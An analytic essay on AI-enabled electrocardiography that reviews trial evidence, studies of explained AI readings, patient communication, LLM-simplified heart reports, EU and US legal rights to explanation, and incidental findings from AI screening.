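*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan in which doctors could act on alerts from software that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of death. The trial included 15,965 adults from emergency departments and hospital wards, treated by 39 physicians. The researchers randomly assigned individual patients to AI alerts or usual care, so the same physician could have patients in both groups.

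In the alert group, the software sent the physician a phone message if the patient's score was higher than 95% of scores in a reference population. About one in ten patients crossed this threshold, because hospital patients are sicker than the reference population. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives the wording: "An ECG indicates high risk of mortality. Please intensively attend to patient's conditions." The message linked to the ECG and the AI prediction but didn't name a suspected disease, recommend a test or explain the score. In Merschel's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), study leader Chin Lin said nobody knew what doctors should do after such an alert, so the team asked them to take it seriously and choose the care themselves.

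Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the usual-care group, or one fewer death for about every 140 patients. The relative reduction was 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 30%, so the true effect could be very small. Almost all the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower with alerts. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, gives the difference as 7 deaths per 100 high-risk patients.

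| Out of 1,000 patients | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 with a high-risk ECG | 23 | 16 |
| About 900 others | 20 | 20 |
| All | 43 | 36 |

About three-quarters of the high-risk patients would have survived the 90 days even without an alert. Nearly half of the deaths under usual care were among patients the software did not classify as high-risk.

News reports focused on deaths from heart disease, which fell from 2.4% to 0.2% of high-risk patients. With roughly 800 high-risk patients in each group, that is about 19 deaths compared with 2, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Heart disease accounts for only about 2 of the 7 deaths avoided per 100 high-risk patients. The score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, so a physician who took the message as a warning only about the heart, as would be natural with an ECG result, would have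 misunderstood it.

It isn't clear how the alerts saved lives. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who wasn't involved, told Merschel that the benefit might come less from the predictions themselves than from doctors spending more time with these patients and testing them more. The trial can't separate these effects because the usual-care group received no alerts. A stricter test would compare the AI alerts with alerts from an ordinary early-warning score, which hospitals calculate from measurements such as pulse and blood pressure. Such a score was among the patient features that correlated most strongly with the AI's predictions. Hospitals wouldn't need the AI if alerts based on that score saved as many lives.

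There are other reasons for caution. Thirteen of the trial's authors could profit from use of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. A later trial of a different AI-ECG result, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), was less encouraging. Hospital patients whose doctors received AI results for low ejection fraction were no more likely to have an echocardiogram than patients in the control group (17.1% compared with 17.3%). Deaths within 30 days were also about the same (4.3% compared with 4.5%), as would be expected if the AI results didn't change what doctors did.

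Still, the Taiwanese trial is good evidence against the claim that doctors can't act usefully on an output they don't understand. It can't show whether an explanation would have helped them do better, because neither group received one. The doctors also responded mostly by giving patients more care, which takes less justification than withholding it. More care also costs money. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports an estimated cost of $59,500 per death avoided, with a confidence interval from a small saving to $385,950.

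### Experiments on explained ECG readings

Testing whether explanations improve judgement requires comparing similar readers with and without them. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, did this with 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena, who each diagnosed 20 ECGs. The AI was simulated and gave the right diagnosis 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations, but the readers believed the AI had. For example, the explanation for an ECG labelled as atrial fibrillation mentioned absent P waves and irregular QRS complexes. The cardiologist deliberately made eight of the 20 explanations wrong or partly irrelevant.

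One group gave its own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's diagnosis and finally the explanation, and could change its answer after seeing each. The other group saw the AI's diagnosis from the start.

| Readers | Correct without AI | Correct with AI diagnosis | Correct with explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, own diagnosis first | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| Experts, own diagnosis first | 66% | 68% | 69% |
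| Novices, AI diagnosis first | Not measured | 83% | 82% |
| Experts, AI diagnosis first | Not measured | 82% | 82% |

The AI's diagnosis helped novices a great deal. Adding an explanation helped by at most four more percentage points, and the effect was not statistically significant. Readers who had first given their own diagnosis were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the switch corrected a mistake or replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The explanations seem to have made the AI more persuasive without making readers much better at judging when it was right.

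The group that saw the AI's diagnosis first did surprisingly well, which goes against the usual advice that readers should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Their scores are almost implausibly high. Novices who accepted every correct AI diagnosis and did as well as unaided novices on the other 30% of cases would score about 84% (70% plus 45% of 30%). The novices in this group scored 83%, which would mean that the AI's mistakes hardly misled them. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from differences between the people in them, because nobody measured how well the AI-first group read ECGs unaided.

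In a companion analysis, *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), the same readers rated how clear, appropriate and useful each explanation was. They did not rate wrong explanations significantly lower than correct ones, even though they had the ECG in front of them. Explanations are supposed to help doctors catch the AI's mistakes, but these readers often failed to notice mistakes in the explanations themselves. Novices rated the explanations higher than experts did, and only novices' trust in AI rose significantly during the experiment. Readers who rated the explanations highly also changed their diagnoses more often after seeing them.

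These experiments are from 2023, and a real model's explanations could be better or worse than the cardiologist's. But a 40% error rate is a reasonable assumption for current systems, because language models still often cite ECG findings that aren't on the tracing.

Cabitza and colleagues tested heatmaps, another kind of explanation, in a parallel experiment in which 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the radiologists gave their own diagnosis first, the less experienced ones had an accuracy of 77% unaided, 84% with the AI's diagnosis and 73% with both that diagnosis and a heatmap. The more experienced ones had accuracies of 81%, 85% and 80%. When the AI's diagnosis came first, adding a heatmap raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to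 assume that heatmaps are harmless.

Cardiac studies of heatmaps have mostly asked doctors for their opinion. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, doctors looked at heatmaps from a model that identifies a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors can't do by eye. The researchers concluded from the doctors' feedback that the maps didn't provide meaningful information. This is understandable, since the doctors had no way of knowing which part of the tracing a correct map should mark.

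The evidence is still limited because developers rarely test explanations on the people who will use them. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology in which 43% of studies didn't assess the quality of their explanations, and only 11% involved clinicians in the assessment.

### What clinicians ask for

Most of the 23 UK clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed didn't mind whether they could understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was accurate. One emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less, because we are overwhelmed with so many things." But the interviewers defined explainability strictly, as the ability to comprehend every step from input to output, and a doctor who doesn't need that could still want to know roughly what a model responded to.

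The same clinicians liked ECGs with coloured highlights, but cared less about how the software produced them. One anaesthetist said a highlight shows that the system has detected something, which "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". This is a risk because the highlight adds the same weight to a wrong conclusion. A few clinicians did want explainable algorithms, partly to learn where a system is weak and partly to reassure patients that doctors understand their machines.

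A doctor can't confirm at the bedside that the software is accurate, so by adding "as long as it is accurate", these clinicians were in effect asking for someone else to test it properly. One of the Stockholm physicians said more directly that AI-ECG must be validated and that it must be clear when a doctor may rely on it instead of reading the ECG or asking a colleague.

Cardiologists in Kyoto were more interested in explanations. *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (She, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2025) describes work with them on software that predicts whether atrial fibrillation will return after catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop the abnormal rhythm. Doctors had strongly resisted an earlier model, which the researchers attribute to its opacity. But the doctors had good reason to distrust that model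 even if they had understood it perfectly, because its specificity was 58%, meaning it raised a false alarm for 42% of the patients whose atrial fibrillation did not return.

She and colleagues showed cardiologists seven ways of explaining a prediction. The four that went into the software were:

- highlighting the important features of the ECG;
- comparing the prediction with the patient's earlier ones;
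- comparing the patient with other patients;
- relating the result to established rules for reading ECGs.

The other three methods were a simulation of extreme ECG outcomes, a display of similar examples from the training data and a view for quick reading. The cardiologists wanted explanations that pointed out something noteworthy, allowed comparison and rested on medical evidence. Two of the four chosen methods are comparisons, which give the doctor more information about the patient than about the model's calculations. The cardiologists found the prototype useful, but the study didn't test whether they made better decisions with it.

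According to Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, clinicians in usability studies find heatmaps "somewhat helpful" for their confidence in an AI reading, but seldom change a patient's care because of them. Greater confidence in a reading is an improvement only if the reading is correct.

### What a clinician needs before acting

To act responsibly on an AI result, a clinician needs to know what the software is for, how it performed in similar patients, how uncertain the result is, where the software is known to fail, and which test or action should come next. The table applies this to the low-ejection-fraction flag and the Taiwanese mortality alert.

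| What the clinician needs | Low-ejection-fraction flag | Mortality alert |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults at risk of heart failure | Adults who have an ECG in an emergency department or on a ward |
| Validation in similar patients | Four US health systems | Two hospitals in Taiwan, average age 61 |
| Uncertainty | Right for about 10% of flagged people who feel well and 59% of breathless ones | About 23% of high-risk patients die within 90 days under usual care |
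| Known failures | Misses more cases in people under 40; more false alarms after a heart attack | Nearly half of deaths are in patients without an alert |
| Next test | Echocardiogram | None specified |

The clinician can have all of this without an explanation of why the model flagged a particular patient, but much of it is missing from the messages clinicians receive. The Taiwanese alert included a request for close attention but no indication of what might kill the patient. The email in the EAGLE trial at least included a suggestion to order an echocardiogram, and the report in the health record added a short description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. This information is more useful than a heatmap would have been, although the doctor would still need to know how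 likely the flag was to be right for that patient.

Validation results and lists of known failures also go out of date when a manufacturer updates the software or a hospital starts using it on different patients. A hospital that tracks how often the software's flags are right should therefore show doctors the current figures next to the result, since a busy doctor won't look for them in a manual.

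### When the model's reasons are worth having

An explanation is most useful to a clinician who can check it, as a cardiologist can when software points to missing P waves. It helps only if the cardiologist also looks at the tracing, which the Siena readers apparently didn't always do carefully enough.

An explanation would also help when a result could mean several things. A physician who receives a mortality alert might look for an infection, a heart attack or a cancer, and knowing what raised the score could save hours. Current methods can't reliably provide this, and even a faithful heatmap wouldn't be enough to identify the cause, because the same change in a wave can have many causes.

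Explanations are probably more useful to developers and hospital safety teams than to doctors. These teams can examine thousands of ECGs at once, and if the explanation maps keep highlighting electrical noise or the marks of one hospital's machines, they can remove that feature and see whether the model still works. An explanation that is wrong in some cases can still give them a useful lead, but a doctor with one patient usually doesn't have time to test it.

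## What the patient should be told

The woman whose ECG the software flagged before her operation needs to know what the flag means so that she can decide whether to have a heart ultrasound. The model's reasons are less useful to her than to her doctor, because she can't compare a heatmap with the tracing or tell whether the software has responded to electrical noise.

"Explaining AI to patients" can refer to any of four things:

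- the result and what it means for the patient;
- the fact that AI produced it;
- the reasons why the AI produced it;
- the choice to refuse, or to have a person review the result.

### What a decision about care requires

A patient needs to know her result and what it means before she can make a decision. To agree to a test, she has to know what it is for, what the alternatives are and what might happen if she doesn't have it. For the woman flagged by the AI, that includes how likely the flag is to be correct.

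She doesn't need to know why the software produced its result. Even if a perfect explanation showed that it had responded to a slightly flattened T wave, she would still have about a 10% chance of a weak heart, and the same ultrasound would show whether she had one. Knowing which information about her the software used is more useful. If it draws on her medical record, and the record wrongly includes a heart attack, she may be the only person who can spot the mistake.

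The patient can refuse the ultrasound, as she can any other test. Having a cardiologist review the AI's flag is less useful than it may seem, because no cardiologist can confirm the flag from the tracing. Doctors use the ultrasound to confirm it instead. A patient who objects to a mortality score can only ask another doctor to reconsider the decision based on it.

### Whether to mention the AI

The strongest reason to tell the woman about the AI is that the doctor can't honestly explain the ultrasound without mentioning it. Her ECG looks normal to a human reader, and the AI's flag is the only reason for the scan. A doctor who said "your ECG was slightly abnormal" would hide where the suspicion came from and how weak it is.

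AI can also change the purpose of a test. Allgårdh and colleagues point out that a patient may have an ECG because of chest pain or before surgery, and that using the same recording to look for future disease turns the test into a form of screening. The patient may not have understood or agreed to that.

There are reasonable objections to announcing every use of AI. Doctors have relied on conventional computer readings for decades without telling patients, and nobody asks for consent to the software in a blood analyzer. Mentioning AI each time takes time and attention, and could make it seem more dangerous or more authoritative than it is. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, cites research suggesting that too much technical information leads patients to defer to the doctor instead of engaging with the explanation. If a hospital runs software on every ECG, patients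 would probably sign a separate consent form without reading it.

These objections are convincing for AI that measures something a cardiologist then confirms, such as an ejection fraction on an ultrasound. A general notice that the hospital uses such software should be enough. The objections are much weaker when an AI output is the reason for a decision and nobody could check it, and the doctor should then mention the AI when explaining the result. Asking for consent beforehand makes most sense when the software looks for things unrelated to the reason for the ECG, especially predictions that some patients would rather not hear.

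Doctors shouldn't assume that patients will be alarmed. One of the Stockholm physicians expected some patients to remain sceptical of computers, others to insist on an AI assessment, and most to be somewhere in between.

### An explanation for the flagged woman

Her doctor could say something like this:

> "Your ECG looks normal to me, but we also use a computer program that looks for signs of a weak heart, and it flagged your recording. Neither I nor a specialist could see what it picked up. The program is often wrong. Out of 100 people like you who get this flag, about 10 turn out to have a weak heart and about 90 don't. The 10 is a rough figure and could be nearer 30. An ultrasound of your heart would show whether you have one. It doesn't hurt, and a cardiologist will read the pictures. I recommend it because we can treat a weak heart, and the anaesthetist would want to know about it before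 your operation. You could wait and see whether you get symptoms, but some people with a weak heart feel perfectly well. If the scan is normal, you don't have a weak heart now, but you may be a bit more likely than other people to develop one later, so I'd like to know if you get breathless or your ankles swell. The computer's flag isn't a diagnosis. You decide whether to have the scan, and if it shows a problem, we'll talk through the treatment together. Do you ever get out of breath on the stairs?"

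This explanation takes about a minute and a half. The "10 out of 100" is a natural frequency, a count of people instead of a probability. All 100 are people the program flagged, so the woman can picture herself as one of them. If the doctor had said that the program detects 85% of weak hearts, which is also true, she could easily have concluded that she had an 85% chance of having one.

The question at the end matters because 10 in 100 is too low if she does get breathless.

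Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation should cover what the system recommends and for which decision, its confidence in practical terms, its main limitations and the alternatives. The suggested test is whether patients can answer questions on these points afterwards. The doctor could check this by asking the woman how many of the 100 people have a weak heart. If she answers 90, the doctor needs to explain the result again.

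If a doctor showed a patient a heatmap with her T waves coloured red, she would probably take red to mean danger and might think it marked the damaged part of her heart. But positions on an ECG tracing represent moments in the heartbeat rather than places in the heart. The heatmap also doesn't show how likely the AI's flag is to be right, what test comes next or whether she has a choice, and it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its result.

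Ankolekar describes a radiologist in the same position, who has a heatmap and an 87% probability that a lump in a patient's lung is cancer. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist realizes the output doesn't explain why.

### What makes patients trust a device

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 US patients to imagine that a health professional had recommended a smartwatch with AI that detects possible atrial fibrillation. In the main experiment, each participant saw 16 pairs of information labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight ways, which the team had taken from earlier interviews with patients and clinicians.

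The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that participants chose a device when its label included the information.

| Information on the label | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a regulator | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| A health professional verifies the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit compared with usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
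| Data sharing only if the patient opts in | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External validation instead of internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive safety checks instead of reactive ones | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The safety checks had no statistically significant effects. None of the eight items explained why the AI gave a particular result, so the experiment can't show how much patients would value such an explanation. But the items came from factors that patients had said influenced their trust, which suggests that explanations of this kind were not among their main concerns.

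The experiment measured what persuades people, which isn't always what they should be told. Mentioning approval increased trust the most. In a second experiment, where participants rated one label at a time, it also roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating for the statement that the label gave them all the information they needed. But a cleared device can raise many false alarms, as EchoNext does, so a patient told only that a device is cleared may stop asking questions too early.

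Verification by a health professional raised willingness to use the device most among people aged 55 and over, by 30 percentage points, compared with 13 or 14 in younger groups. A hospital can fairly promise this verification for atrial fibrillation. But no clinician can verify a low-ejection-fraction flag, so promising it there would reassure older patients with a check that can't be done. The hospital could truthfully promise that a doctor will decide what to do about the flag.

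Labels showing high rather than low accuracy raised willingness to use the device by 21 points among people with high reading health literacy, but by only 8 points among those with low literacy. The labels gave accuracy separately for people with and without atrial fibrillation. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether using a natural frequency instead would have narrowed the gap, but that would be worth trying.

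The participants were volunteers from a research registry, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. They were also choosing an imaginary watch, which is a calmer situation than having just received a worrying result. Even so, they were cautious, agreeing in 63% of the single-label ratings that they would seek a second opinion.

### Seeing the result before or after a visit

Patients disagree about when they want to see an AI result. For *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 patients about a tool that predicts the risk of depression after childbirth. One patient thought people should come to the office and have someone explain the chart carefully. Another wanted to see the result in the patient portal (the website or app where patients read their records) before the appointment,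 because visits leave little time to think.

Both wishes are sensible and could apply to a heart result. The interviews also covered fears specific to the depression tool, such as that a high score might bring in child protection services, so they can't show how many heart patients would prefer each option.

The patients wanted a professional to help them interpret the output. They had trouble understanding the numbers, particularly why the tool recommended a referral when the risk was above 30%. One said of a result in the portal, "I'm thinking that it's accurate for me." A woman who found "Low LVEF Detected" in her portal might reasonably think the same and take it for a diagnosis.

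In the United States, the patient's preference may not determine how they learn of an AI prediction. The 21st Century Cures Act requires health organizations to give patients access to their electronic health information without delay, so, as Benda and colleagues note, a patient may see a prediction before discussing it with anyone. NYU Langone Health's *AI tool creates more understandable cardiology reports* reports that patients can receive raw results they don't understand and grow anxious while they wait for an explanation, and that researchers have linked immediate release to a dramatic increase in questions to clinicians.

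Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, measured this anxiety in 100 heart patients at a hospital in Xiamen, China. The patients filled in a six-question anxiety scale after their echocardiogram, after receiving the standard report, and after reading a plain-language version written by a language model. The average score rose from 8.4 to 20.1 after the standard report and fell to 12.8 after the plain-language one.

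The direction of these changes is believable, but their size is doubtful. Every patient read the standard report first and there was no control group, so some of the fall may reflect time passing or the patients' expectations. The scores are also oddly uniform. Among patients over 60, anxiety rose by 144% on average with a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points, and people rarely react so similarly. The patients had all been in hospital before with a heart attack or heart failure, so they had more reason to fear bad news than the woman with the flag.

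It is better to ask patients at the time of the ECG how they want to hear the result, and to warn them that it may appear in the portal first. Delaying every result would take away the quick access that some patients value. The hospital can also attach a plain explanation to each flag, so that a patient who opens it before they can reach a clinician at least learns that most such flags are false alarms.

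### Explanations written by language models

Few hospitals have enough staff to write a plain explanation of every heart scan, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. In an early study at NYU Langone Health, GPT-4 explained 100 echocardiogram reports that doctors had written. Five specialists judged 73% of the explanations suitable to send to patients without changes. They rated 84% as entirely correct and 16% as mostly correct. Readers without medical training found 97% of the explanations easier to understand than the original reports.

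In one error, GPT-4 wrongly inferred that the amount of fluid around a patient's right lung was small. According to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT makes echo reports readable for patients*, the specialists considered none of the explanations with wrong or missing information potentially dangerous. But 9% of the explanations contained about half of the important information or less. Omissions are harder to catch than invented details because a reviewer who reads only the plain-language version sees nothing wrong.

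Sun and colleagues used a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and gave it the patient's diagnosis and previous scan as well as the current one, so that it could explain whether the heart had improved. This helps people with long-term heart disease, who often care more about the change than the measurement. Before the anxiety study, the team tested the system on 60 older cases. In one, the model detected a fault in the heart's electrical conduction and wrongly inferred that the patient needed a pacemaker, an error that could have frightened a patient reading it at home. Clinicians rated the model's accuracy 4.8 out of 5 but its recommendations only 3.9, which suggests that it was better at restating findings than at giving advice. In the anxiety study, a clinician reviewed every explanation before a patient saw it.

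*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.2 out of 5 and of the simplified versions at 4.0. About 7.2% of the simplified reports contained an error, and 0.9% contained a clinically significant error, so a hospital that sent out 1,000 reports without checking them would send about nine with a clinically significant error.

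The 0.9% comes from only two studies, so it is a rough estimate. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and current models probably make fewer errors. A more basic problem is that the ratings measure how well people felt they understood a report, so a clear, confident and wrong explanation could score highly.

Hospitals don't yet routinely use AI to write summaries of heart scans for patients. The British Society of Echocardiography's position statement, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (2026), classes automatic patient summaries as still in research and development.

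These results don't carry over easily to AI-ECG flags. When a language model simplifies an echocardiogram report, everything the patient needs to know about the findings is already in the report, and a reviewer can compare the two texts. A flag is only a few words long and doesn't include the chance that it is right for this patient, so a language model explaining the flag would have to supply that itself. If the model looked at the tracing to find the reason for the flag, it might well invent one, as language models often do with ECGs.

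Studies of chatbots answering heart patients' general questions also found gaps, although the models are now old. The review *Large Language Models in Cardiology* includes a test in which GPT-4 answered 25 questions about atrial fibrillation. Twenty-one answers were appropriate, but six lacked some necessary content.

For common flags, a hospital would be better off writing the explanation once. Cardiologists and patients could agree on a standard text with a few versions, such as one for people who feel well and one for people who are breathless. The doctor would then choose the version that fits the patient. The hospital could test the text on patients and update the numbers as its own results came in.

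### Whether the doctor has to explain in person

A doctor doesn't have to write every word a patient reads. If an echocardiogram shows no change since last year, a plain summary that a clinician has checked against the report is probably better than a phone call two weeks later. The summary arrives sooner, and the patient can reread it or show it to a relative.

The clinician still needs enough time to make the comparison. Someone who approves a hundred summaries in an hour will miss errors like the invented pacemaker. Some patients might accept even less checking. In a radiology survey described by the company RT Medical, 54% said they would be somewhat or very comfortable with AI summaries that no physician had edited. But respondents may not have known how often the summaries are wrong.

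When a result is new and the patient has a decision to make, she needs a conversation as well as an approved text. Someone has to talk with the woman to learn that her father died of heart failure, or that she thinks a "weak heart" means she could drop dead at any moment, and to ask about the stairs. That person doesn't have to be the doctor who ordered the ECG. A nurse who knows what the flag means and can arrange the ultrasound could do it just as well, and might have more time.

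Time is the practical obstacle. In interviews by Benda and colleagues, patients, health professionals and developers all thought a health professional was probably the best person to help patients interpret AI output, but they added that professionals might need training and dedicated time. One health professional asked how long it would take to explain each alert. Explaining the woman's result takes a few minutes, but a clinic that screens thousands of ECGs will have hundreds of such conversations, most of them about false alarms. Hospitals should include those hours in the cost of the software.

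### The right to an explanation under European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people something close to a right to an explanation. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15 entitles people who face such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

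In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained, in a case about an Austrian woman. A phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data equal weighting, and showed her a score that suggested her credit was very good. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court concludes that an explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

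The full judgment, on the legal database BAILII, requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because ordinary people couldn't follow it. The company has this duty even if its system is complex. If it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

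The judgment also suggests that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This works well for credit, since anyone can understand that a higher income would have helped. It would be nearly useless for an AI-ECG flag, because a woman who learned that taller T waves would have prevented the flag couldn't check the claim or act on it.

### Whether a doctor's involvement removes the right

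These GDPR rights apply only when a decision is solely automated, but in medicine a doctor usually makes the decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

The court had already limited this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* explains that the agency only calculated a score, and a bank employee made the final decision to refuse a loan. According to Arthur Cox's summary, the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Mondaq's legal commentary *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* concludes that human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if it includes real deliberation.

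By this standard, the flagged woman probably has no claim, because her doctor looks at her history, judges how likely the flag is to be right and offers a test that she can decline. A patient would have a stronger case if a hospital refused her an operation because of an AI mortality score and a doctor merely signed the form. Even then the outcome would be uncertain, because the SCHUFA case concerned a contract with a bank, not medical care.

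The less a doctor thinks about an AI output, the stronger the patient's legal claim to an explanation of it. But if the doctor has thought about it, the patient can ask the doctor, whose explanation will probably be more useful than an account of the software's logic.

A doctor's involvement doesn't affect the general right of access in Article 15. Patients can still ask a hospital for the personal data it holds about them, which should include an AI flag in their record.

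### Why the AI Act's right misses most heart software

Article 86 of the AI Act looks more promising, because it covers decisions that an organization makes "on the basis of" an AI output, even if a person makes the final choice. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights, they can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The woman's doctor could give that explanation without knowing why the model flagged her.

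The current official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, limits this right to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used for credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. AI-ECG software is normally high-risk under Article 6(1) instead, as Allgårdh and colleagues note, because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Article 86 therefore doesn't cover most of the software that reads ECGs and heart scans, although Ankolekar writes as if the right applied to medical AI in general.

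A medical device can sometimes fall into both groups. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* gives the example of a mental health app that reads facial expressions. For heart patients, the more relevant part of Annex III covers access to public health services. According to the AI Act Service Desk's examples, this part covers software that assesses whether a person is eligible for preventive screening. It doesn't cover software that only identifies people who need preventive care, as long as nobody uses the output to prioritize or exclude them.

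If a public health service used AI-ECG scores to decide who could have an echocardiogram, a patient refused one might have an argument under Article 86. That argument would depend on what the manufacturer intended the software for, and it might not succeed.

Emergency triage is also on the list, but the Service Desk's example is software that prioritizes patients without clinically assessing or diagnosing them. Triage software may instead count as a medical device, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including those in Annex III, don't apply until 2 December 2027.

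### Disclosure laws in US states

Some US states require disclosure of AI use in healthcare, but their requirements differ. California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that are written by generative AI. These messages must include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Texas's SB 1188, passed in 2025, requires health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients, even though they must also review the AI's output.

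The flagged woman would therefore have a stronger claim in Texas than in California to be told about the AI. The California law would apply if a chatbot wrote to her about her ECG and nobody checked the message, but it doesn't cover the flag. Neither law requires anyone to tell her how likely the flag is to be right.

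## Findings nobody asked for and predictions of future disease

Disclosure laws cover whether patients learn that AI played a part in their care, but not whether a doctor should pass on a finding that nobody was looking for. The woman whose ECG was flagged had the test because of a minor operation, and neither she nor her surgeon had asked whether her heart was weak.

### How one test becomes many

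Once a hospital has stored an ECG, it can run several programs on it at little extra cost. Opportunistic screening means looking for disease on a test done for another reason. Doctors have always come across unexpected findings, such as a lump in the lung on a heart scan, but software can check every recording for the same set of diseases.

Unrequested findings are especially likely with ECGs. Allgårdh and colleagues point out that doctors order ECGs readily, often as part of a broad first assessment in an emergency department, and repeat them over time. AI-ECG could therefore produce findings about many people who never sought advice about their hearts. The models that Shaulian and colleagues review also look for metabolic diseases and illnesses that affect the whole body.

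False alarms become more common as hospitals add programs. If a hospital ran ten programs on each ECG, and each program wrongly flagged 5% of people without the disease it looks for, about 40% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The real share would probably be lower because one unusual ECG could trigger several programs, but each repeat ECG would add another chance of a false alarm.

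Calcium in the arteries of the heart, a sign of plaque, is usually a real finding on chest CT scans, but it is very common. Patel and Williams (2026), in *Coronary artery calcium score*, cite a pooled analysis in which 52% of patients had it. Americans had about 24.5 million CT scans covering the chest in 2023, not counting heart scans. If half of them showed calcium, that would be about 12 million scans in a year, although some of those patients would already know they had heart disease.

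### Incidental, prognostic and actionable findings

An incidental finding is unrelated to the reason for the test. A prognostic finding is an estimate of future disease or death. Some findings are both, as when software predicts atrial fibrillation from an ECG recorded before surgery. A risk estimate that the patient asked for is prognostic but not incidental.

A finding is actionable if the patient or doctor can do something about it that is likely to help.

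| | Actionable | Not clearly actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Disease the patient may have now | A badly narrowed heart valve | A slight valve leak that needs no treatment |
| Disease or death in the future | A high risk of heart attack that drugs can lower | A high risk of death with no identified cause |

Whether a finding is actionable also depends on the patient, since a narrowed valve may not be actionable in someone too frail for a valve procedure. An obvious next test isn't enough to make a finding actionable either. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial with 23,745 participants in which a model selected people at high risk of atrial fibrillation for testing. Doctors diagnosed it or a related rhythm problem in 5.63% of high-risk people in the AI group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that could easily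 be due to chance. The figure was 9.41% among those who had the test, but people who accept a test may differ from those who don't.

### When a doctor has a duty to tell

The argument for a duty to disclose a finding has four premises:

1. The finding is valid for patients like this one.
2. The disease is serious.
3. Treatment or prevention is available.
4. The patient wants to know, or at least hasn't refused.

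One of the Stockholm physicians relied mainly on the third premise and told Allgårdh and colleagues that if doctors can prevent or delay a condition, it is "unethical not to inform the patient".

The accuracy a finding needs depends on what the doctor would do next. The flagged woman's 10% was enough to offer an ultrasound but not to start drugs. A condition's seriousness can count for or against disclosure, because it makes a correct warning more valuable but a false one more frightening.

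The third premise is the most open to dispute. In *Ethical challenges in biomarker research and precision medicine*, an interview study in dermatology, some patient representatives thought patients would want to know about an unexpected finding only if there was a cure. Other people might want to know so they could make plans about work or children. The lack of a treatment therefore weakens the doctor's duty to volunteer a finding, but it's a poor reason to withhold it from a patient who asks.

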